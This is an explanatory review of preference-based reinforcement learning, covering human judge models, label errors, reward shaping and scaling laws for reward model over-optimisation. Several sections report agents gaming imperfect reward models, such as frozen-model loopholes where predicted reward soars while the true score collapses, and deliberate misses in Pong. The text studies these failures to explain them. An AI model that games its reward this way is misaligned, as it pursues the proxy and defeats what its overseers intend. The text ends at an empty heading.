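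Long games make this worse. Wang and colleagues allow a reward of up to 1 per step, so the total rewards of two ten-step games can differ by 10, and the lowest slope shrinks exponentially as games get longer. For an Atari game with thousands of steps, the bound is too large to be useful.

This upper limit is probably very loose, because it applies the lowest slope to every comparison, even though most pairs may differ by much less than the largest difference. Wang and colleagues conjecture that a local measure of the slope could replace the global one. This is plausible because nobody has to compare a very good game with a very bad one if there are games of intermediate quality. Ten comparisons between neighbours that differ by 1 cover the same distance as one comparison across a difference of 10, and the slope of the curve is about 0.2 for each of them. Chess ratings work this way, since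 beginners seldom play grandmasters. Short clips also help, because two clips usually differ by less than two whole games do.

### When nobody knows the curve

Nobody knows the exact curve for human judges, and it may vary from person to person. *Sign-SZPO* (Zhang and Ying, 2025) uses only the direction of each preference and doesn't estimate its size. The algorithm makes a small random change to the policy's weights, then runs the old and new versions for a judge to compare. It moves the weights in the direction of the change if the judge mostly prefers the new version, and in the opposite direction otherwise. It doesn't need the curve because it never fits a reward model.

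This is consistent with Lemma 2 because the judge in Zhang and Ying's theory compares the average returns of two batches of games, not two single games. A batch in which half the games end in A and half in C represents an even gamble between them and has an average return of 0.5, so comparing it with a batch of games that all end in B shows whether x is above 0.5.

Comparing single games can favour the worse policy. Suppose x is 0.9, one policy always ends in B, and another ends in C 60 per cent of the time and in A otherwise. A nearly error-free judge who compares single games will prefer the second policy about 60 per cent of the time, although it earns 0.6 on average and the first earns 0.9. If the judge compares batches of five games instead, the second policy wins only when all five of its games end in C, which happens about 8 per cent of the time.

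The remedy has limits. The judge may be unable to reliably identify the better of two policies if they are close in value. Zhang and Ying show that the difference at which this can happen shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the batch size, up to logarithmic factors, so halving that difference may take four times as many games per batch. They also acknowledge that people may not be able to average a large batch accurately. Their guarantee is weaker than that of Wang and colleagues, because their algorithm approaches a policy that no small change improves much, which may not be the best policy overall.

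They tested the algorithm on two simulated robots, with synthetic judges that followed either the logistic curve or a straight line. The table gives average final returns over 50 runs. ZPG is an earlier method of theirs that also compares policies directly but assumes the logistic curve. The last row shows PPO with a reward model that also assumes the logistic curve.

| Method | Half Cheetah, logistic judge | Half Cheetah, linear judge | Hopper, logistic judge | Hopper, linear judge |
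|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-SZPO | 1,589 | 1,542 | 3,055 | 3,006 |
| ZPG | 1,734 | 1,346 | 3,079 | 2,831 |
| Reward model and PPO | 9 | −37 | 195 | 195 |

When the assumed curve was wrong, ZPG's performance fell by 22 per cent on Half Cheetah and 8 per cent on Hopper. Sign-SZPO's fell by 3 and 2 per cent, which is within the margin of error. When the assumption was right, ZPG did only slightly better than Sign-SZPO, so ignoring the sizes made little difference on these tasks. That fits the coin-toss argument, since the robots' movements are mostly deterministic and the agent rarely has to weigh uncertain outcomes.

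The reward model did badly with both judges, so the wrong curve can't be the main reason. Every method used only one comparison of two games between updates, which may be too little to fit a reward model. Zhang and Ying report no score-trained agent and no human judges, so the experiment doesn't measure how far any of these methods is from score training.

### Feedback once per episode

When judges compare whole games, the agent does not learn how much better one game was or which of its many actions made it better. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, separate these two problems by first studying an agent that receives its exact total reward, but only at the end of each episode.

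In many environments, the delay costs surprisingly little. Chen and colleagues give an algorithm that comes within ε of the best return after a number of episodes roughly proportional to

C × H³ / ε²

where H is the number of steps in an episode. The coverability C is small if a single spread of situations and actions includes, in reasonable proportion, everything that any policy would encounter. The formula leaves out a factor for the complexity of the functions that the agent has to learn. The result is worse than a comparable guarantee for rewards at every step by a factor of only about H.

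Their Theorem 3 extends this to agents that receive only a Bradley-Terry comparison of two episodes. As ε shrinks, the number of episodes needed grows in the same way, so replacing exact totals with comparisons doesn't permanently limit performance here either. But the flat curve is still a problem. Chen and colleagues scale the total reward of an episode to lie between 0 and 1, which keeps the differences small, and the theorem omits a constant that depends on β. That constant can be very large if the judge is nearly error-free on that scale.

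In other environments, learning without a reward at each step takes far more data. In Theorem 4, Chen and colleagues construct a family of two-step problems in which d numbers describe the reward. An agent that receives a reward at each step needs roughly d²/ε² episodes, while one that receives only the total needs a number that grows exponentially with d. Doubling d therefore quadruples the first number and roughly squares the second. The theorem concerns exact totals, but Chen and colleagues regard comparisons as weaker feedback, so these problems are unlikely to be easier to learn from comparisons. Atari agents whose judges compare 1.7-second clips have an easier task, because each label narrows the cause of the preference down to clips of 25 steps.

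The favourable theorems also depend on how the agent learns. In the algorithms of Chen and colleagues, the agent chooses its reward function and its estimate of future rewards together, favouring combinations that predict a high return, which leads it to test them. They show that fitting the reward model first and then using it to explore can fail completely. The agent may get stuck where it collects no data that would correct the model, and in the worst case no amount of practice is enough. The agents of Christiano and colleagues also train on a separately fitted reward model, so the theorems don't guarantee that they will avoid this failure, even with a judge who follows the Bradley-Terry formula exactly.

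## Where human judgments and the game score differ

A judge who prefers the clip with fewer points may have made a mistake, may want something other than points, or may be guiding the agent toward behaviour that earns more points later. Follow-up questions would often reveal which. A judge who made a mistake would change the answer when asked again. A judge with a different goal would keep it, even after watching both games to the end. A judge who was guiding the agent would also keep it, but would choose the higher score when comparing two finished games. Nobody asked the Atari judges of 2017 and 2018 these questions, so researchers have inferred the causes from the labels, the reward models and the agents' behaviour.

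### Slips

In the experiments by Ibarz and colleagues, judges mislabelled 5 to 10 per cent of pairs. These errors did serious damage only in Montezuma's Revenge, probably because points are so rare there. Suppose that only 5 per cent of 6,800 pairs differ in points and that the judge mislabels 5 per cent of all pairs. Of the 340 pairs that differ, the judge labels 323 correctly. The other 6,460 pairs should all be ties, but the judge mistakenly records a preference for 323 of them, so about half of the preferences in the data are errors. In a game where almost every pair differs, the same error rate leaves about 95 per cent of the preferences correct.

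Short clips cause milder errors. In Qbert, the reward model trained on human preferences did not distinguish between colouring one block and colouring two within a 25-step clip, while the model trained on synthetic labels did. Over 1,000 steps, both models' rewards followed the score well, and the pattern was similar in Hero. Missing such details may therefore have little effect on an agent's performance, as long as the judge gets the larger differences right.

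### Goals other than points

Researchers sometimes want an agent to pursue a goal other than a high score. Christiano and colleagues trained an Enduro agent to keep level with other cars. After about 1,300 comparisons and 4 million frames, it stayed almost exactly level for much of the game, although changes in the background confused it. Faster driving earns more points in Enduro, so this agent should score less than one that overtakes, even if it has learned its task well. With 800 comparisons, they also taught a simulated cheetah to move forward on one leg.

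Some disagreements with the score come from the instructions given to judges. Judges of the Reacher arm had to prefer a clip in which the arm stayed at an intermediate distance from the target over one in which it was near for a while and far away for a while. The true reward is linear in distance, so it can rate the two clips equally. A judge who follows the instructions will then disagree with the score, and counting that disagreement as a mistake would overstate how careless judges are.

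### Hints that trap an agent

In Pong and Breakout, the 2018 judges valued hitting the ball more than scoring points. The agents learned that it was sometimes worth missing the ball, because the restart offered an easy hit. The 2017 instructions for Breakout list hitting the ball first, ahead of breaking blocks, so the wording may have encouraged the judges' preference. The Pong instructions mention only getting the ball past the opponent and keeping it from passing one's own paddle, so the judges probably added the preference for hitting the ball themselves. Additional human labels improved the Pong agent considerably, which suggests that it had performed poorly at least partly because it had too few labels.

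In Montezuma's Revenge, the judges tried to help by penalizing deaths, which do not lower the game's score, and the agent became passive. The instructions may have contributed here too, since the 2017 version described a clip in which the agent dies as "definitely bad".

Punishing deaths can stop an agent from trying. Suppose the agent attempts a jump to reach a key, succeeds one time in ten, and otherwise dies. If the key is worth 1 and a death is worth 0, an attempt is worth 0.1 on average, so the agent keeps practising. If the reward model also assigns −1 to a death, an attempt is worth 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, and standing still, at 0, is better. Jumping is better than standing still only once the agent succeeds more than half the time, which it won't do without practice. Once it stops jumping, the judge no longer sees clips of jumps and can't correct the reward model.

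Ibarz and colleagues expected human judges to do best in games that demand exploration. The judges did prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction, but this led to what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", in which the agent repeats the same fruitless behaviour.

Such a pit can form when judges favour steps towards a goal but treat a step back as no worse than standing still. Suppose the goal is 20 steps away, each step forward has a reward of 1, reaching the goal has a reward of 10, and everything else has a reward of 0. The table shows the total discounted reward, with γ = 0.99.

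| Behaviour | A step back earns 0 | A step back earns −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Walk to the goal and stop | 26.4 | 26.4 |
| Step forward and back forever | 50.3 | 0.5 |

In the first case, pacing back and forth earns almost twice as much reward as reaching the goal. Subtracting reward for the step back removes the incentive to pace. The hint is therefore safe only if the agent loses as much by retreating as it gained by advancing, and judges who simply pick the clip with more progress may not impose that loss.

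### Hints that helped

Human labels beat synthetic ones on Ant, Enduro and BeamRider. In Ant, the researchers instructed the judges to favour standing upright and to use speed only as a tie-breaker. The true reward also included a simple handwritten bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful. In Enduro, the instructions mentioned only passing cars and not being passed, but the judges chose to reward any progress towards passing as well. Ibarz and colleagues think the BeamRider judges also gave useful hints, but don't say what those hints were.

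These hints probably didn't trap the agent because following them quickly led to what the score rewards. A car that closes in on another soon has to pass it or fall back, and an upright robot can start walking. But in Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to risk dying to make progress, so a hint against dying discourages the progress that the score rewards. This explanation is a conjecture, since all the evidence on human labels comes from single runs that weren't designed to compare hints.

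Hints can also come from a language model. In *Motif* (2023), Llama 2 70B compared pairs of text messages from NetHack, a dungeon-exploration game. It rated a message that mentioned a staircase above "It's solid stone", because a staircase offers a way to make progress, and rated an empty message and the one about stone as equally good. A reward model learned from these comparisons, and agents trained only on its predictions reached a higher game score than agents trained on the score itself.

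Preferences beat the score here, but the language model brought knowledge of the game that the score-trained agent lacked, as the demonstrations did in 2018. The choice of judge also matters. When asked about NetHack, another language model, FLAN-T5 XXL, misidentified it as a first-person shooter, and a judge with so little knowledge of the game is unlikely to give good hints.

Researchers can also keep the score and add the learned reward to it. Nayak, Shaik and colleagues did this in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) for a simulated off-road vehicle that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. People compared 350 pairs of routes and ticked reasons for their choices, such as safe clearance or a shorter path. With the learned reward added, the vehicle's success rate rose from 67.5 to 77.5 per cent.

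The gain came from more than the comparisons alone. When the reward model learned from preferences without reasons, the success rate was 65.0 or 66.7 per cent, depending on how much weight the learned reward had. Adding only a penalty for large or abruptly changing rewards raised it to 75.0 or 81.7 per cent. Keeping the learned reward smooth may therefore have mattered as much as knowing the judges' reasons. With only four test scenes, the study is too small to settle this.

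### What people judge in a clip

The standard formula assumes that people add up the reward within each clip, a quantity known as *partial return*. People who reward progress seem to be doing something else, because they consider where a clip leaves the agent. One alternative is that they judge *regret*, which is how far the agent's actions fall short of the best available ones:

regret = Σ [ V*(sₜ) − Q*(sₜ, aₜ) ]

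sₜ is the situation at step t, and aₜ is the action the agent takes. V*(sₜ) is the average total reward that perfect play would earn from then on. Q*(sₜ, aₜ) is the same quantity if the agent first takes aₜ and then plays perfectly. The difference V*(sₜ) − Q*(sₜ, aₜ) is zero for the best action and positive for any other.

A third possibility is that people judge the *change in expected return*:

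change = reward in the clip + V*(end of clip) − V*(start of clip)

If actions have certain results, this is simply the regret with the opposite sign.

In a hypothetical game, a delivery van loses 1 point for every move, gains 1 for every coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination, ten moves away. Each coin disappears when the van collects it. In one of two clips, the van drives three moves in the wrong direction and picks up two coins. In the other, it drives three moves straight towards the destination.

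| Clip | Reward in the clip | V* at the start | V* at the end | Change in expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detour for coins | −1 | 40 | 37 | −4 |
| Straight ahead | −3 | 40 | 43 | 0 |

The Bradley-Terry formula predicts that people will choose the detour 88 per cent of the time if they judge by partial return, but the direct route 98 per cent of the time if they judge by regret.

When luck plays a part, a decision can also look good by change in expected return but bad by regret. Someone who buys a lottery ticket and wins has more money than before, so the change in expected return is positive. But buying the ticket was a bad decision on average, so the regret is positive too.

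The evidence so far favours regret over partial return. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) summarises a 2022 study in which the regret formula predicted people's choices better and led to learned rewards that matched the intended goal more closely. That study used a small grid world where each action's result was certain, so it couldn't separate regret from change in expected return.

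### Why a learned reward can train better than the score

The formula for change in expected return also explains how a learned reward can be easier to learn from than the score. If judges choose by this quantity, the reward model can fit their choices by giving each step the value

r + V*(next situation) − V*(current situation)

where r is the true reward for the step. Over a whole clip, the intermediate V* terms cancel, and the sum is exactly the change in expected return.

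In the van example, a move towards the destination earns −1 + 41 − 40 = 0, and a move away without a coin earns −1 + 39 − 40 = −2. The agent learns which move is better as soon as it makes one. With the true reward, both moves earn −1, so the agent learns the difference only after reaching the destination, perhaps after many failed attempts. The agent gains nothing by pacing back and forth, because the V* terms cancel whenever it returns to where it started, leaving only the true reward.

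The judge's estimates don't need to be accurate. If the judge consistently uses some other rating of situations in place of V*, it cancels in the same way and the best policy doesn't change. Researchers call a hint of this form potential-based shaping. Inaccurate ratings can slow learning, but they can't create the traps described above. Real judges may be less consistent, and a network trained on a few thousand of their answers will reproduce their judgments only roughly.

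A reward that trains an agent well can still describe the goal poorly. In the van example, the learned reward for a perfect journey totals zero whether the journey ends with 50 points or 500, so it doesn't show how much a delivery is worth. It also depends on the map. If a new road opens, 50 points for reaching the destination is still the right reward, but the learned values continue to favour the old route. Christiano and colleagues relied on the true reward to conclude that hints had helped on Ant and Enduro. Without a score, it would be harder to tell whether a hint had led the agent to the goal or only to behaviour that the judges liked.

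### Training and prompting the judges

If people don't choose as the formula assumes, researchers can change the formula or try to change how people choose. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried the second approach in a delivery game like the example above. They first taught participants the exact rewards, so the experiments tested only how people turned a known goal into choices. Each participant then compared up to 50 pairs of clips, with at most three moves per clip. In the table, p is the probability of a shift at least as large as the observed one if the intervention had no effect.

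| Intervention | People per group | Shift towards partial return | Shift towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display the partial return or regret of each clip | 39 to 43 | p < 0.01 | p < 0.01 |
| Teach people to calculate it, then use the same game | 10 | p < 0.01 | p < 0.01 |
| Teach people to calculate it, then use a new game | 10 | p < 0.01 | none |
| Change only the question | 9 | p < 0.05 | p = 0.69 |

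Displaying the numbers isn't practical when nobody knows the true reward, but it shows that people's choices can move in either direction. The last intervention takes the least effort because it changes only the question people answer. A control group was asked "Which path do you prefer?", a second group "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and a third "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The question about outcomes moved choices slightly towards partial return. The question about decisions could do little to bring choices closer to regret, because the control group's choices already fitted regret fairly well.

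Participants taught to calculate regret also agreed with their rule more often than those taught partial return, averaging 6.3 against 4.2 on a scale from 1 to 7. But regret is harder to calculate. In the new game, the group taught regret found it harder to concentrate (2.4 against 1.2, where 7 is very difficult), and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that fatigue is why the training didn't affect that group's choices.

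In a version of the game with tunnels that moved the van to a random place, ten people per group answered each question. Neither new question significantly shifted choices towards its target. "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to encourage judging by change in expected return, but it significantly shifted choices towards regret. Researchers therefore can't assume that a question has the effect its wording suggests.

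The p-values probably make the evidence look stronger than it is. The tests treat comparisons as independent, but in the smaller experiments each person made about 50 of them, and one person's answers tend to be similar. With nine or ten people per group, a few unusual participants could account for much of any difference between groups.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also fitted reward functions to the labels and calculated the best policy for each. They counted a policy as near-optimal if it closed more than 90 per cent of the gap between random and perfect play. Labels from people who had been trained or asked a new question usually led to near-optimal policies more often than the control group's labels did. The clearest exception was the group that learned to calculate partial return and judged the same game. Their choices fitted the formula better, but the reward functions learned from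 those choices did worse.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the limited information that partial return provides. When two clips are equally long, adding a constant to the reward at every step doesn't change which one has the higher partial return. In the delivery game, however, a constant that makes the reward for each move slightly positive can lead the van to drive around forever instead of delivering. Only pairs in which one clip ends early can rule this out, and they made up 72 of the 500. People who judge by regret also consider what could happen after the clip, so their answers contain information about the destination even when neither clip reaches it.

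In the 2017 Atari experiments, judges were told to consider only what happens in the clip. This instruction fitted the formula, but it also discouraged them from using their knowledge of what usually happens next. The Enduro judges used that knowledge anyway, which helped the agent. Nobody has run the Atari experiments with different questions, so it is unknown how much the wording matters there.

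### When judges overlook the difference

People can also choose badly because they overlook something. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) distinguishes pairs that are hard to judge because the options are close in value from pairs that are hard to judge because the difference is hidden. Judges split almost evenly in both cases, so the standard formula gives the two options about the same value.

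Xing models this by letting the judge's attention vary from pair to pair:

log-odds of choosing option 1 = η + β × (value of option 1 − value of option 2)

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of choosing option 1 to the probability of choosing option 2. η is a habitual leaning, for instance towards whichever option comes first. β is the consistency factor from the Bradley-Terry formula, but here it is higher when the difference is easier to notice. A judge's error rate is therefore not a reliable measure of the size of a difference, because an even split may mean a small difference or little attention. Halving a known β roughly quadruples the number of labels needed to find out which option is better. When β is unknown, no number of ordinary labels can separate the effect of attention from that of value.

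Uneven attention can reverse a ranking even when most judges are right about every pair. In Xing's example, options A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0. Suppose judges prefer A to B 60 per cent of the time and A to C equally often, but prefer B to C 88 per cent of the time because B's advantage over C is easy to see. The Bradley-Terry formula can't match all three figures. If each pair appears equally often, the best fit gives A a reward of about 0.98, B about 1.11 and C zero. An agent trained on these rewards will favour B over A, although judges usually preferred A to both B and C.

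Votes on language models show weak signs of this kind of inconsistency. On the website Chatbot Arena, people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. Xing analysed 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models and found that no single list of scores could account for all the results (p = 0.008). The misfit was small, and it weakened when Xing counted ties as half a win for each model. Something other than attention could also have caused it, since different people voted on different questions.

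Judges' response times may help to distinguish pairs that are close from pairs whose differences are hidden. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The researchers had set the angles, so they knew the true difference in every trial. People took an average of 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. A single choice carried almost no information about the size of the difference (0.0001 bits), while the response time carried 0.035 bits. The same change in angle affected the most sensitive person's choices six times as strongly as the least sensitive person's.

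Labelling software could record response times without any extra work for the judge. But 0.035 bits is still very little, and tilted bars are much simpler than clips of a game. A slow answer about two game clips could mean that the clips are equally good, that the difference is hard to find, or that the judge needed time to understand the scene.

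## What happens when an agent optimises an imperfect reward model

A reward model can match every label and still train an agent badly, because the labels cover only behaviour that the agent has already shown. As the agent changes its behaviour to increase the predicted reward, it reaches situations that nobody has judged. Researchers use the term *distribution shift* when the data a model makes predictions on no longer resemble the data it was trained on.

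Errors do more harm in a reward model than in most neural networks because the agent searches for whatever the model rates highly. Suppose an agent could follow any of 1,000 strategies, and the reward model rates 999 of them correctly but gives one useless strategy the highest reward. The model would be 99.9 per cent accurate on randomly chosen strategies, but an agent that maximises predicted reward would choose the useless one.

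### Labels collected only at the start

Christiano and colleagues tested collecting all the labels at the beginning of training. The reward model then learned only from early, clumsy play, and the agents did poorly. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to very long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events indefinitely.

The reason may be that random play wins so few points. Its average score is −20.7, or about one point won for every 70 lost. Early clips therefore show the ball passing the agent's paddle many times but hardly ever passing the opponent's. A reward model can learn from such clips that losing a point is bad without learning that winning one is good. It would then rate an endless rally as perfect play, although the score stays at zero.

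Christiano and colleagues attribute the failure to when the labels were collected. The situations an agent visits change as it learns, so early labels capture only part of the true reward. A shortage of labels is probably not the cause, because the Atari agents in these tests generally had 5,500 synthetic labels, as many as in the main experiments.

### Reward models frozen after a successful run

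A reward model updated throughout an agent's training should do better, since its labels cover both clumsy and skilled play. To test this, Ibarz and colleagues took the reward model from the best run in each of their Atari games, froze it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch.

The new agent started with a finished reward model, yet it did not do significantly better in any game than agents whose reward model was still being trained. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where its predicted reward rose dramatically while its score collapsed. The published training curves show only one run per game for these three, so they don't indicate how often a collapse happens.

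The labels covered the first agent's route through the game, but the second agent could take a different route and find loopholes in the reward model that the first had never tried.

Badly timed rewards are one kind of loophole. A label applies to a whole clip, so the reward model may attach the reward for an event to the moments just before it. Suppose picking up a key deserves a reward of 1, but the model gives 0.1 for each of the last ten steps before the key and nothing for the key itself. Clips that contain the whole approach still get the right total, so the model fits those labels well. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, an agent that walks up and takes the key collects 0.96, while one that hovers in front of it gets 0.1 at every step, for a long-run total of 10. Ibarz and colleagues note that an agent can exploit this kind of imprecision over short stretches in games where the timing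 of rewards matters.

Agents with online feedback also found loopholes, but didn't keep using them. Once an agent spends much of its time on an exploit, the judge sees clips of it and prefers the alternatives, so the reward model learns to reward the exploit less. Ibarz and colleagues sometimes saw the score drop temporarily as predicted reward rose, especially when some labels were wrong. They found persistent exploitation only with frozen reward models.

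The correction takes time. On the full schedule, the judge answers about five questions per 100,000 steps by the end of a run. Those questions show ten clips, so an exploit that takes up a tenth of the agent's time appears in about one of them. The correction also works only if the judge dislikes the exploit. Online feedback didn't free agents from the reward pits in Montezuma's Revenge, because the judges' preferences had created them.

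### A large model in place of the judges

The Atari experiments show that true reward can collapse, but not how far an agent can train before it does. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, where the policy is a language model, its observation is a written instruction, and its behaviour is the answer it writes.

To measure small differences in quality, Gao and colleagues would have needed more human comparisons than they could afford, so they replaced the people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters (adjustable weights). They defined the true reward as the score from this *gold* model. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one with the higher score. Gao and colleagues used 90,000 of these labels to train smaller reward models, called proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

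They then optimised answers against a proxy using either reinforcement learning with PPO or best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers from the language model and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. In both cases, they tracked the gold reward as the answers diverged from the initial model's.

To measure how far the answers had moved, they used the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = average of ln [ P_new(answer) / P_initial(answer) ]

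The KL divergence is the natural log of the ratio between the probabilities that the new and initial policies give to an answer, averaged over answers from the new policy. If training makes the model always give an answer that it initially gave once in 1,000 attempts, the KL divergence is ln 1,000, or about 6.9. The distance d in the formulas is the square root of the KL divergence, about 2.6 in this example.

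### The law and its peak

For reinforcement learning, the gold reward followed the curve

R(d) = d (α − β ln d)

R(d) is the improvement over the initial model, measured in standard deviations of the gold score. The constants α and β depend on the reward model and its training data. Earlier formulas use β for the judge's consistency, which is a different quantity. When d is small, the α term dominates and R(d) rises. As d grows, the β term grows faster than the α term, and R(d) eventually falls.

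The peak is where the slope is zero:

R′(d) = α − β ln d − β = 0

so ln d = α/β − 1, and the peak lies at

d = exp(α/β − 1)

At this distance, the bracket in the law equals α − β(α/β − 1) = β, so the peak's height is βd. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.3, the peak is at d ≈ exp(2.33) ≈ 10.3 and its height is about 3.1. The table gives the rest of the curve.

| Distance d | KL divergence | Gold reward R(d) |
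|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 25 | 2.6 |
| 10.3 | 106 | 3.1 |
| 20 | 400 | 2.0 |
| 28 | 784 | 0.0 |
| 40 | 1,600 | −4.3 |

The improvement falls to zero when d reaches exp(α/β), which is always e (about 2.7) times the distance at the peak. Beyond that, the trained model is worse than the one it started from. The curve is fairly flat around the peak, and at half the best distance the agent already has more than four-fifths of the highest reward. Stopping somewhat early therefore loses less reward than continuing too long.

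The law is a curve fitted to data, not derived from theory. Gao and colleagues tried several forms and kept this one because the others fitted worse, extrapolated worse or needed another constant. It can't be right very close to the start of optimisation, where its slope is infinite.

For best-of-n sampling, the curve is R(d) = d(α − βd), which peaks at d = α/(2β). This form was chosen using data with n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for n up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning moves much further from the initial model than best-of-n sampling does for the same gain, so we can't infer a safe distance for one method from a safe distance for the other.

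### What moves the peak

With the number of labels fixed at 90,000, a larger reward model moved the peak further out and made it higher. For reinforcement learning, one value of α fitted reward models of every size, while β fell smoothly as the models grew. A small change in β matters because the peak's position depends exponentially on α/β. In the example, reducing β from 0.3 to 0.25 moves the peak's position from 10.3 to 20.1 and raises its height from 3.1 to 5.0.

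More labels also raised the gold reward and reduced over-optimisation, though α and β changed less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing, which gives a loss of 0.693. The loss on unseen pairs was 0.686 with 2,000 comparisons and 0.655 with 8,000. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.684 and did not raise the gold reward, so improving the models required new comparisons. The threshold depends on the task, since the robots in the 2017 work learned well from 700 comparisons.

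A larger policy didn't over-optimise sooner. Models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold reward at almost the same distance from the initial policy. The larger one started with a higher gold reward and gained less. Gao and colleagues compared only these two sizes, so they could have missed a trend.

Developers often keep the policy close to where it began by subtracting a penalty from the reward as the KL divergence from the initial policy grows. In these experiments, the penalty worked like ending the run sooner, in that training stopped earlier on the same curve but the curve was no higher. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their settings.

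### Why reward falls instead of levelling off

Random errors in a reward model would make it less useful, but they wouldn't by themselves make true reward fall. Suppose the predicted reward is the true reward plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution. When the agent raises the predicted reward, the share of the increase that is real is

variance of true reward / (variance of true reward + variance of noise)

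If the two variances are equal, an answer with 2 points more predicted reward has 1 point more true reward on average, so further optimisation still helps.

The true reward can fall only if the errors differ from independent normal noise. Gao and colleagues think distribution shift is mainly responsible. Their example is answer length. If longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model may learn to reward length itself. The policy then writes longer and longer answers, to the point where extra length no longer improves them. Gao and colleagues had seen policies write very long answers where a short one would have been better.

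A larger or better-informed reward model may therefore delay the fall by remaining accurate further from the initial policy.

### How far a fixed set of comparisons can go

Gao and colleagues didn't find a simple rule for the effect of label count. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one and test it. Their limit on the gain in average true reward is

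gain ≤ σ √( 2 × min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } )

M is the number of comparisons, K is the largest KL divergence the policy may have from its starting point, σ is the standard deviation of the true reward among answers, and p is the share of all answers that suit a given prompt.

The formula comes from a bound on the best of m random draws from a normal distribution, which on average is at most σ√(2 ln m) above the mean. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt, so the agent can do little better than pick the best of those 2pM. K sets a second limit, because a policy that must stay close to its starting point can't always give the best answer, and the smaller of the two limits applies.

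The table shows the limit from the comparisons alone, with an invented p of 0.01.

| Comparisons | KL divergence at which the limit becomes flat | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.0 | 2.5σ |
| 10,000 | 5.3 | 3.3σ |
| 100,000 | 7.6 | 3.9σ |
| 1,000,000 | 9.9 | 4.5σ |

Each tenfold increase in comparisons adds less than the one before. Aouad and colleagues also prove that a suitable choice of pairs and reward model can get within a constant factor of the limit, even when the judge makes Bradley-Terry errors.

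Their experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they varied how strongly they optimised against it and recorded the highest gold reward. They fitted these peaks with a constant plus a multiple of √(ln M). For the smallest proxy with error-free labels and best-of-n sampling, this formula explained 99.2 per cent of the variation. A curve in ln M explained 99.0 per cent, one in √M 80.3 per cent, and a straight line 57.1 per cent.

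The evidence that returns diminish steeply is strong, but the exact shape of the curve is less certain. For the smallest proxy, the fits of √(ln M) and ln M were statistically indistinguishable, and ln M fitted slightly better when the labels contained errors. For the two larger proxies, √(ln M) did better in the tests.

In the formula, the gain levels off but never falls, because K is an upper limit and a larger K still allows every policy that a smaller K allowed. The proof also assumes an ideal reward model, which gives every answer its expected true reward given the labels. An answer that nobody compared gets only the average reward, so optimisation doesn't favour it. Ordinary neural networks can give unfamiliar answers rewards that are far too high, which is why Aouad and colleagues warn of over-optimisation if K grows faster than ln(pM). They fit their law only to the peaks, so it doesn't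 describe how quickly reward falls afterwards.

This limit doesn't apply to all preference training, because it depends on several assumptions. The proof assumes that the rewards of different answers are independent, so comparing two answers provides no information about any others. Real reward models generalise from one answer to similar ones. The proof also assumes that researchers choose the pairs without any information about the rewards. Online feedback violates this assumption, because the agent's later clips come from behaviour that earlier labels have improved. The experiments selected or reweighted existing answers and didn't train a policy. Reinforcement learning needs a larger KL divergence for the same gain, so the values in the table shouldn't be used as its stopping points.

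### Over-optimisation without a separate reward model

Some methods train a language model directly on comparisons. The best known, direct preference optimisation (DPO), raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both changes against the initial model. These changes in probability act as an implicit reward, so there is no separate reward model for the policy to exploit.

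In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They ran each method with seven settings for how far the model could move from its starting point. GPT-4 judged how often the model's summary was better than one from the dataset. With all three methods, this win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence from the starting model grew. Runs that let the model move further did best after only 25 per cent of the training data.

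Gao and colleagues' law fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in d did about equally well, so the fit is stronger evidence that win rates rise and then fall than that they follow this particular formula. The largest model, however, showed little or no over-optimisation with IPO.

An example in the paper shows how a model trained without a reward model can still go wrong. A prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C. One label ranks A above B, another ranks B above A, and nobody has compared C with either. The loss depends only on the relative probabilities of A and B, and it is lowest when they are equal. A model that gives A and B a probability of one half each achieves the lowest loss, but so does a model that puts almost all its probability on C and splits the rest equally between A and B.

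In a small artificial task, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO, IPO and SLiC all shifted probability onto sequences that were not in the training data. Real datasets leave far more answers uncompared. They also found that how accurately a model's implicit reward ranked pairs of answers had little relation to the quality of its summaries. DPO and SLiC showed almost no correlation, and the weak correlation for IPO disappeared among models of the same size.

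Correcting one known bias doesn't solve the problem. Rafailov and colleagues added a term that discourages long answers, and the 2.8-billion-parameter model still over-optimised.

### Where a gold model differs from a person

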